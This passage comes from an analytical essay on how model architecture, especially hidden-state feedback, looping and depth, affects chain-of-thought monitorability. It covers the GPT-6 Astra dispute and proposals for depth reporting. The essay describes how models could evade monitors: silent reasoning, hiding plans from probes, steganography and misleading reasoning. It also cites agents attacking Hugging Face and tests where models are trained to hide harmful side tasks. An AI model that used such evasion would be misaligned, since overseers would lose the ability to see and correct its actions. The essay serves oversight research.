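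Wang and colleagues trained models with a billion parameters on up to 400 billion tokens. These matched or approached standard models trained on about 1.5 times as many tokens, and the feedback added less than 1% to the computation needed to write each token. It added more to training, because a network normally processes all the tokens of a training text at once, but with feedback each token depends on the finished state of the one before. The researchers instead ran the network over the same text two or three times, moving the hidden states one place to the right after each run. They did this only in the last quarter of training, so training on 400 billion tokens took as much computation as standard training on 512 or 600 billion, depending on the schedule. A standard model could have trained on 600 billion tokens with the computation the longer schedule used, so feedback saves little or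 no training computation (author's own arithmetic). It is more attractive if good training text is scarce.

The design may also shorten written reasoning. Without examples to follow, the base models often wrote less before answering when they used feedback. The effect was weaker after instruction training, possibly because the example solutions in that training included every step. Wang and colleagues consider shorter reasoning an advantage, since the hidden state can hold intermediate results that a standard model would have to write down. For someone who monitors the text, shorter reasoning is the design's main drawback.

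Wang and colleagues say that feedback adds no asymptotic depth when the model writes, while Sheffield and colleagues count the design as very deep. Both are right because they count different things. With or without feedback, a 64-layer network that writes 1,000 tokens performs a calculation up to 64,000 layers long. In a standard transformer, the written tokens divide that calculation into stretches of 64 layers, but in a full-bandwidth transformer, a hidden path runs alongside the tokens through the whole calculation.

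The trained models seem to use very little of that path. Wang and colleagues took four mathematics answers, averaging 420 tokens, and tried to rebuild the model's stored hidden states from the finished text. They used three runs over the whole text, so no chain of hidden computation could pass through the layers more than three times. The rebuilt states differed from the originals by only about 1.2%, and the most likely next token was the same in 99.88% of positions. This fits the training, which also used three runs and so taught the model to use feedback over only two tokens. Longer training with feedback could teach it to use longer chains, and small differences between hidden states can still matter. But anyone with the weights could use this kind of replay to check how much of the permitted depth a model uses.

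In November 2026, Xiong and colleagues published an improved design in which every part of a layer can read results from the same depth or deeper at the previous token. It adds about 1.1% to the computation for each token and outperformed the full-bandwidth design at all three model sizes tested. On the smallest model, it was worth up to 1.38 times more training data. On the largest, with 4 billion parameters, it raised average accuracy over 17 tests from 45.1% to 47.0%. Developers who refuse to feed hidden states back would give up gains of this size, or larger ones if the method works better in bigger models.

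### Stored states that defeat the limit

A cap on loops can fail if a later loop overwrites what an earlier loop stored, because the first loop at the next token can then read the later loop's result. The table compares the longest unreadable path for 64-layer networks that each write 1,000 tokens (author's arithmetic).

| Design | Layers run per token | Longest unreadable path, in layers |
|---|---|---|
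| Standard transformer | 64 | 64 |
| Two loops with separate storage | 128 | 128 |
| Two loops, the second overwriting the first | 128 | 64,064 |
| Full-bandwidth transformer | 64 | 64,000 |

In the third design, each new token can add 64 layers to the chain, even though the network never runs more than two loops. But the limit holds if the second loop reads what the first one stored, because information still moves only upwards.

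A developer can prevent this by giving each loop its own storage, though this uses more memory. To check this, an outsider needs to know which loops can read which stored states, because the second and third designs can have the same number of loops. Other changes inside a layer can also increase depth. Kimi-K3, an open model, replaces part of its attention with a running summary that passes from token to token. As with Mamba, the calculation can run largely in parallel, so Sheffield and colleagues consider it somewhat concerning but far less so than full feedback.

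### Assessing DiffusionGemma

Sheffield and colleagues classify Google's DiffusionGemma, a text diffusion model, as deep because it passes hidden states from one round of revision to the next. LLaDA and Dream, two other text diffusion models, pass on only the draft, so each round starts again from readable tokens. If a hypothetical model took 50 rounds, passing on hidden states would make it about 50 times deeper by this measure.

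Depth shows how much hidden reasoning the design allows, while Google DeepMind's own study examined how much of the model's reasoning people can decode. A developer who accepts that people can often decode it could still remove the hidden states as a precaution.

Removing them wouldn't guarantee readable reasoning, so Sheffield and colleagues also discuss a stricter rule that limits each run of the network to a small amount of text. They would be comfortable with a sentence per run but not with 10,000 tokens. An outsider could check fairly easily whether developers follow this rule, but it would take away much of the speed that makes text diffusion attractive.

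### Training a model not to prepare

None of these design limits stops a network from preparing words far ahead. A standard transformer can carry a plan across fifty tokens without any feedback, so a developer who wants shorter plans has to change the training.

One option is the method that Wu, Morris and Levine used in 2024 to test whether models prepare for later tokens. In ordinary training, the hidden state h(s) of token s receives a learning signal from the prediction made at that token and from every later one:

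signal to h(s) = Σ ∂(error at t) / ∂h(s), over all t ≥ s.

Myopic training keeps only the term in which t equals s. The network can still read its earlier hidden states, but training no longer adjusts them to make later predictions easier.

Myopic training would remove the reward for some plans but not others. In a couplet, choosing a rhyme at the line break may not help predict the first word of the new line, in which case myopic training wouldn't reward choosing one there. But in the sentence about the accountant, the network has to work out "accountant" straight away to predict "an", so even the signal from the very next token rewards the plan. Myopic training also doesn't limit silent problem solving, since a model can learn to answer "84" at once from the signal on that answer alone.

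Myopic training hurt performance more in larger models in Wu and colleagues' tests, so it could hurt a leading model considerably. Some later work does the opposite of myopic training. Wang and colleagues let errors from later runs adjust the hidden states that earlier runs produced, and their models did worse when the researchers blocked this feedback. A developer who combined the feedback with myopic training would therefore lose part of the feedback's benefit.

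Developers can also choose how many tokens the model predicts at once. Multi-token prediction adds extra outputs and trains the network to minimise

Σ −ln p(token t+k | text up to t), for k from 1 to n.

Training a model to predict the next n tokens at each step is ordinary training when n = 1. When n = 4, the network has to make information about the next four tokens available in its current hidden state. That should encourage foresight, and a probe would probably find a longer horizon. The network might not plan more in the stricter sense, because it could predict the fourth token without using that prediction to choose the first. Keeping n at 1 avoids this pressure, but the model then can't write faster by using the extra outputs to draft several tokens together. Keeping n at 1 also doesn't limit the horizon, because ordinary training already produces models that prepare rhymes.

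An outsider can't reliably tell from finished weights which learning signals the developer blocked. The developer would have to show the training code, or let testers train a small model with the same recipe and run planning tests on it. The small model's results might not carry over to a larger model.

If developers train a model directly against planning, they can't easily tell whether the training has worked. Suppose a developer trains a probe to find the coming rhyme at the line break and penalises the model whenever the probe finds it. The model could stop preparing the rhyme, or it could store it in a form the probe can't read. It could also go back to the rhyme word when it needs it, as the largest Qwen and Llama models already do. In all three cases the probe would stop finding the rhyme, and the training would appear to have worked.

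Reinforcement learning, by contrast, may lengthen the planning horizon. Hanna and Ameisen conjecture that it encourages planning because a model that writes its own text has to continue from its early mistakes. Existing comparisons of base models with their later versions don't isolate this effect. A better test would train two copies of one base model, the first by reinforcement and the second by imitating the first's successful answers. Both would see the same problems and similar text, but only the first would have to recover from its own mistakes. If the first copy then prepared words further ahead than the second in tasks outside its training, that would support the conjecture. The test would need interventions as well as probes, because reinforcement can make text more repetitive, and a probe might then predict later words that the model hadn't planned.

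Even a clear result would leave developers with a difficult choice, because they use reinforcement learning to produce much of a modern model's reasoning ability. They can cap depth and still use reinforcement learning, but nobody has shown that they can use it at full strength while keeping learned planning below a chosen distance.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

The dispute began at the start of September 2026, just before OpenAI released Astra, when The Information published *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*. According to the article, Astra used recurrent depth, also called looping, and OpenAI was limiting the technique to keep the model's chain of thought legible.

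Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if this was true, OpenAI appeared to have crossed one of the AI industry's few "redlines". Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn the move was "potentially reckless". He pointed out that investigators had relied on chains of thought to work out how OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July.

It isn't clear that OpenAI broke any written rule. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that developers, all else equal, prefer architectures that need a chain of thought for serial reasoning until interpretability methods offer similar insight. A model with a few loops still needs a chain of thought for sufficiently long reasoning. The condition "all else equal" also leaves a company free to choose a deeper design if it performs better.

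Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied within hours. He wrote that the depth of the computation graph for OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, "is within a factor of two of GPT-4", and that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". He also called chain-of-thought monitoring fragile and said it was getting harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, listed first on the 2025 paper on monitorability, made similar statements.

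Some of the reporting was confused. Looped models can still write out their reasoning, as Raschka points out, although Kahn describes the final answer as their only output in natural language. Reusing layers adds hidden computation before each token, just as adding layers would. A 32-layer network that runs twice isn't necessarily harder to monitor than a 64-layer network that runs once. Raschka concludes that looping is a tiny change and that a larger ordinary model would raise the same issue.

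Doubling the number of layers may still matter. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites an estimate from open models that a model needs only 1.3 times as many layers to double its silent time horizon. At that rate, doubling the layers would make the horizon about six times longer (author's own arithmetic). The estimate is shaky, because other differences between the models could explain the pattern, and repeating layers probably helps less than adding new ones. The post also gives a rough estimate that a model would need six to eight times as many layers to double its ability to evade monitors in one set of tests. If both estimates are roughly right, adding layers improves silent problem solving much faster than it improves evasion.

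GPT-4 may also be the wrong comparison. Sheffield and colleagues think OpenAI's best models before Astra could have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as those models. Astra made a large jump in silent ability and is harder to monitor than its predecessors, but neither fact shows that looping was the cause.

Critics also worried about what OpenAI and other companies might do later. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research noted that Pachocki's statement would be true even if Astra had a depth "dial" that was set low but that OpenAI could easily turn up. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, replied to Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't. He urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard with careful technical specifications.

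Pachocki promised more detail about the architecture. His statement left several things open:

- How deep GPT-4 is. OpenAI withheld its architecture when it released the model, so outsiders know Astra's depth only as a multiple of an unknown number.
- How many loops Astra runs, if it loops at all. The author of the forum post guesses three or four.
- Whether Astra would perform better with more loops, either immediately or after a little extra training.
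- Whether the figure covers one token or a whole text, and how any loops store their hidden states.

The last point matters most for the depth limit. Two designs in the table above run the same number of layers per token, but one's unreadable path is about 500 times longer than the other's.

### Asking companies to report depth

A week after Astra's release, Redwood Research proposed that companies report regularly on all general-purpose models at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier. The reports would also cover prototypes used only internally, partly because a company can abandon an unsuitable design more easily at an early stage. The proposal doesn't require a report before training, although a company can already calculate a model's depth at that point.

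Each report would give the rough distribution of depth across these models, including the depth of the deepest one in significant use. Outside evaluators would verify the report, but they might not need to see the architecture. Redwood suggests interviewing employees and giving them a way to alert the evaluators if the report is false. This protects trade secrets, but it works only if employees understand the whole system and feel safe speaking up.

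Pachocki gave a multiple, as Redwood recommends, but it was a multiple of a closed model's depth, and no outside evaluator had confirmed it. If OpenAI had given Astra's depth as a multiple of Gemma 3's and published its counting method, outsiders could have converted the figure themselves.

Redwood also wants companies to share evidence about how well people can monitor their models, and to let outside experts run their own tests. In one suggested test, a model works on an ordinary task while secretly pursuing a harmful one, and a monitor reads its reasoning. Testers would first simply ask the model not to get caught, then improve the prompt, and then train the model to hide what it is doing. A model that evades the monitor only after heavy training is less worrying than one that does so when asked. Companies would repeat such reviews about every six months, and possibly whenever a new design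 greatly increased depth.

Under the proposal, each company would publish its own policy on which designs it considers risky, what evidence would show that they are safe, and how it weighs performance against monitorability. It would also reveal roughly how much of its research goes into such designs. The proposal sets no maximum depth, so a company could comply fully and still build a very deep model, but other people would know about it and could object.

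Some people want a binding limit instead. In *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, a forum discussion about hidden reasoning that people can't read, participants debate whether a limit should depend on architecture or on monitoring tests. One participant argues that tests alone would make models look safer than they are and suggests that companies commit to both. This seems right, because a depth limit would miss a shallow model that has learned to reason efficiently without writing its reasoning down, and a test could miss a deep model that behaves well only during testing.

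Neither kind of rule limits how far ahead a model plans its words. A company could keep its model's depth low, pass every monitoring test and report everything Redwood asks for, and the model might still choose the end of a paragraph before writing the first word.

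## What a short horizon would and would not do for safety

Suppose developers could limit how far ahead a model prepares its words and how much it works out silently, and outsiders could check both limits. These limits would do little to keep the model's abilities near human ones, though supporters of imitation might expect them to. The limit on silent work could considerably help people who monitor models, by making the text a better guide to what the model is doing.

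### Short steps add up

A chain of thought lets a model work in small steps and keep the results in text. Most people can't multiply two ten-digit numbers in their heads, but anyone who knows the school method can do it on paper for the same reason. A developer who halved the number of layers could make up for it by letting the model write twice as much.

A model can also plan in its written output instead of internally. A model that could prepare only two words ahead might still produce good couplets by first listing pairs of rhymes and then writing a line to end on each word. The limit would move the planning into the text, where readers can see it, but wouldn't make the model less capable.

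Long chains of steps work only if the model rarely makes mistakes or usually catches them. If each of 1,000 steps is right 99.9% of the time and a single mistake ruins the result, the model succeeds in 37% of attempts. If it also catches nine out of ten mistakes, it succeeds in 90% (author's arithmetic). So a limit on each step could reduce ability by making the steps less reliable, but better checking could make up for that.

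METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calculates a 50% time horizon in much the same way as the silent one, but for agents that can write out their reasoning and use tools. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, but warned that its tasks can't reliably measure longer horizons. That addition was still the latest update in METR's log on 6 October, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

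The hidden steps behind such results have probably stayed short. Sheffield and colleagues would be surprised if any closed model had an NLS depth above 34,000, twice their upper bound for open models with a written chain of thought. Developers have mostly lengthened the written reasoning instead. Metavert lists a horizon of about 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released three months later. At face value the horizon more than doubled, though the margins of error overlap. Sheffield and colleagues expect depth to grow by 22% a year, which is about 5% in three months (author's own arithmetic).

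These horizons overstate how much work a developer could hand over without checking it. At 80% success, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 is only about 70 minutes, and METR's tasks are tidier than most real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues from data inside OpenAI and Google that models manage far shorter tasks in practice, and that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than popular forecasts implied. But even a one-hour horizon would be well beyond what most models can do without writing out steps, so the written steps must add a great deal.

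### What else a human-level limit would have to cover

Speed and the number of copies would need separate limits, as they would for a cognitive emulation. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, partly because they need fewer actions. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent works five times as fast as a person and never stops. In one week it does 21 weeks of work for a person with a 40-hour week, and fifty copies do about 20 years' work. The gain from copies applies only to work they can divide among themselves. METR makes a similar distinction when it counts 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Some dangerous work does divide easily, though, such as persuading a million people one at a time. NLS depth does not reflect speed or the number of copies, because Sheffield and colleagues do not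 count longer writing or text exchanged between agents as extra depth.

Whether to limit a model's memory is a harder choice. People forget most details of a project within a year, while a model can reread its old notes word for word. A developer could make the model forget by deleting the notes, but an overseer would then lose a readable record of what the model knew and planned. Long plain-text notes are better for oversight than short ones, even though they take the model further from human limits.

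A model can also know far more than any one person, and knowledge can replace reasoning. A chemist who remembers a reaction doesn't need to work it out, and a model may remember results from thousands of fields. To limit a model to one person's knowledge, developers would have to leave material out of its training and restrict its searches, because it could otherwise look up much of what they left out.

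Evidence from Anthropic suggests that ordinary use of AI models can have a large combined effect. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR examined the company's internal data and concluded in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace. METR's range was 1.3 to 3 times, and it attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's own research. Staff told METR that they used the models mainly as assistants, not as independent researchers. Outsiders can't check the estimate properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. If it is roughly right, models working under human direction have sped up a whole company's progress, and limiting their hidden planning wouldn't have addressed that.

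### What a limit adds to reading the chain of thought

UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it works as intended. A limit on how much a model can work out without writing it down improves monitorability, because it makes an innocent-looking chain of thought better evidence of what the model is doing.

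Suppose a model attempts sabotage in one run out of 1,000. Let s be the share of attempts it can plan without writing anything down, and u the chance that a monitor misses an attempt planned in writing. If the monitor reads only the chain of thought, it misses an attempt with probability

s + (1 − s) × u.

The table shows how often a run that the monitor passes would contain sabotage, assuming no false alarms (invented figures).

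| Situation | s | u | Sabotage among passed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit on silent work, clear text | 50% | 5% | 1 in 1,900 |
| Strict limit, clear text | 0% | 5% | 1 in 20,000 |
| Strict limit, unclear text | 0% | 50% | 1 in 2,000 |

The strict limit makes the monitor's approval about ten times more reassuring when the text is clear, but nearly all of that benefit disappears if the text becomes unclear.

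In practice, no limit would reduce s to zero, because some harmful acts take hardly any reasoning. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* concludes from the attack on Hugging Face that evading oversight takes less hidden reasoning than its author had assumed. A model doesn't have to devise its whole plan silently if it can first find somewhere to think unobserved.

How well a model can be monitored may depend on whether it has to write out long reasoning, particularly when the reasoning is hard and complex. The Frontier Model Forum calls this only "plausible", and there is little direct evidence for it yet.

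A shorter word-planning horizon might also make it harder for a model to settle on an answer early and then write a chain of thought that justifies the answer but didn't produce it. The model would struggle to do this if it couldn't carry a conclusion from one sentence to the next in its hidden states. But if a user writes "My manager thinks the answer is 4", the model doesn't need to carry the answer, because it can look back at the 4 whenever it writes a token, much as the largest Qwen and Llama models look back at a rhyme word. To stop this, a developer would have to prevent the model from rereading its prompt, but the model needs to reread the prompt to do its job.

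### What the text can leave out

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) warns that a chain of thought can become unfaithful, encoded or illegible, and that leading models can increasingly reason without one. Limiting how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down mainly addresses the last problem. A model with this limit can still write a misleading explanation, or use words in a private sense that readers don't recognise.

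Developers often train one model on another's outputs, a method called distillation. Sheffield and colleagues warn that a shallow model could learn skills from a deeper one this way that it couldn't have learned by itself. They are especially concerned about steganography, which means hiding messages in ordinary-looking text, and want companies to disclose when they train on the outputs of deeper models. Because of distillation, an effective limit on depth would have to cover the model that supplies the outputs as well as the model on sale.

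Even an honest chain of thought helps only if the monitor understands it. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) describes two steps, from a model's internal computation to its text and from the text to the monitor, each with different limits. For example, a model might honestly write that it is skipping a safety check, but in jargon that the monitor can't follow. Another model might give a false reason for opening a payroll file, and the monitor might still stop it because the text mentions the file. A short horizon affects only the first step, from computation to text.

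Pushing more planning into text would also give monitors more to read, and most of those monitors are AI models. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) describes an analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and the nonprofit SaferAI. At OpenAI, a reasoning model reviews about 99.9% of the work of internal coding agents, roughly half an hour afterwards. At Anthropic, people read about thirty summaries a week.

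*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) suggests that losing the text may matter less than the visible-reasoning argument implies. The researchers gave models hints and could detect from a model's internal states whether it had relied on one, both when it reasoned in text and when it reasoned in hidden states. Detection depended more on access to those states, and on any visible mismatch between the reasoning and the answer, than on the form of the reasoning. But whether a model used a hint is a yes-or-no question, and reconstructing an unfamiliar plan is much harder. The researchers also leave open whether detection would still work after reinforcement learning.

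### How much depends on architecture?

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, and Pachocki attributes the wider decline in chain-of-thought monitoring to causes other than architecture. Sheffield and colleagues consider the cause of Astra's decline unclear, but they think the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant part of it. Unlike them, Pachocki knows the architecture, but he put off explaining his reasons, and his company has a stake in the answer. If he is right, a cap on depth wouldn't have prevented the decline.

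The UK's AI Security Institute treats architecture as one danger among many. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) draws on interviews with 25 experts and a review of research. It concludes that today's oversight relies on properties of AI systems that are likely to erode unless somebody intervenes, and it identifies more than twenty ways this could happen. Designs that let a model reason in hidden states would severely weaken current monitoring, according to UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*. The experts disagreed about whether such designs will replace reasoning in text.

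*Loss of Oversight* also discusses memory. Current systems store memories and communicate in text, but future ones might store memories as lists of numbers, or keep changing their weights between sessions. In a summary of the report, Jordan Taylor recommends that developers preserve text-based reasoning and memory where possible. He also wants them to keep measuring what a model can do in a single forward pass, because this ability can change without a new architecture.

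The institute followed this up in December with *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), which found that many of the properties that make systems monitorable were weakening, some faster than expected. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, Astra could solve, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. No model the institute had tested earlier exceeded about six minutes. The 40-minute figure is somewhat higher than the 30.9 minutes in OpenAI's system card, but either is a large jump. If Pachocki's statement about depth is accurate, a cap at twice GPT-4's depth would have permitted Astra.

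### Testing the three arguments

Because the three safety arguments assume different things about a single step, a finding about planning can damage one and leave another untouched.

| Argument | What it assumes about a single step | What would break it | Effect of planning further ahead | Effect of planning differently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output imitation | Nothing | Outputs that stop matching a person's in new situations | None by itself | Less reason to expect the match to last |
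| Process imitation | Humanlike reasoning at a stated level of description | Unexplained processing that changes decisions | Breaks it only if the description covers word planning, or if the plan changes a decision | Breaks it at the level the description covers |
| Visible reasoning | Too little silent work for a complex harmful plan, and words with their usual meanings | More silent work, or text that misleads | None if the model only prepares words | None as long as dangerous reasoning still has to appear in clear text |

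The safety argument from output imitation still holds when a model plans far ahead, because the guarantee from a close match in KL divergence doesn't depend on how the model chooses its words. The argument is weaker in new situations, where nobody has checked the match. Its defenders can reply that humanlike planning is one piece of evidence about those situations, since a model that plans like a person is more likely to keep behaving like one.

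The value of this evidence depends on how often models that plan like humans still behave differently from them. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer thinks a model has a 50% chance of behaving like a good clerk in unfamiliar cases. If 80% of models that behave like the clerk also plan like the clerk, but so do 60% of models that don't, finding humanlike planning raises the chance to only 57%. Changing the facts halfway through a letter might be a better test. If 90% of the good models and 20% of the others pass it, a pass raises the chance from 50% to 82%. Nobody has measured the real rates. Evidence about planning is most useful for situations that a developer can't safely stage, such as a real opportunity to take control of a company's computers. For unfamiliar cases that a person has time to handle, letting the system ask that person is the better solution, as Cohen and colleagues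 propose.

Planning far ahead is a bigger risk for process imitation, but the length of the plan alone is seldom the problem. Suppose a component of a cognitive emulation checks invoices and prepares its comments eight words ahead, while a bookkeeper prepares three. The description of its reasoning still holds if the component decides whether to flag an invoice before it chooses any words, and the words can't change that decision. But if a half-prepared phrase such as "everything appears to be in order" makes approval more likely, the description leaves out something that influenced the decision.

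Conjecture could repair the argument by describing the component's decisions and showing that word planning can't change them. A tester could replace one planned phrase with another and check that the component still flags the same invoices. Passing this test would give limited assurance, because current tools miss many plans. A more serious problem is that a model may reason with concepts that people don't have. The experts interviewed for *Loss of Oversight* disagreed about how common such concepts are and how much they matter. If the component sorted invoices by a property people have no word for, no description in human terms would be complete, even if the component planned only one word ahead.

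The usefulness of monitoring visible reasoning depends on how much a model can work out without writing it down. In *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Delaney, Guest and Araujo base the case for monitoring on the idea that AI systems, like humans, need to think in steps to solve complex problems. But people can take those steps without writing anything down, and if a model could do the same, the argument would fail. The argument would still hold for a model that prepared the wording of a whole paragraph in advance, as long as it couldn't also work out a harmful plan without writing.

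Defenders can repair the argument by limiting it to harms that should require written reasoning. A developer would list those harms, test how much of the reasoning the model can do silently, and leave a margin. For harms that take less thought, the developer would rely on restricting and checking the model's actions. Taylor recommends that risk assessments also forecast whether such properties will last, so that safety arguments don't "silently expire". Mathematics problems are only a rough stand-in for planning sabotage, but Astra shows how quickly a margin can disappear. Before Astra's release, a developer might have assumed that no model could silently solve a problem that takes a person half an hour. Astra exceeded that limit, even though it would have been five times the best level the institute had previously measured.
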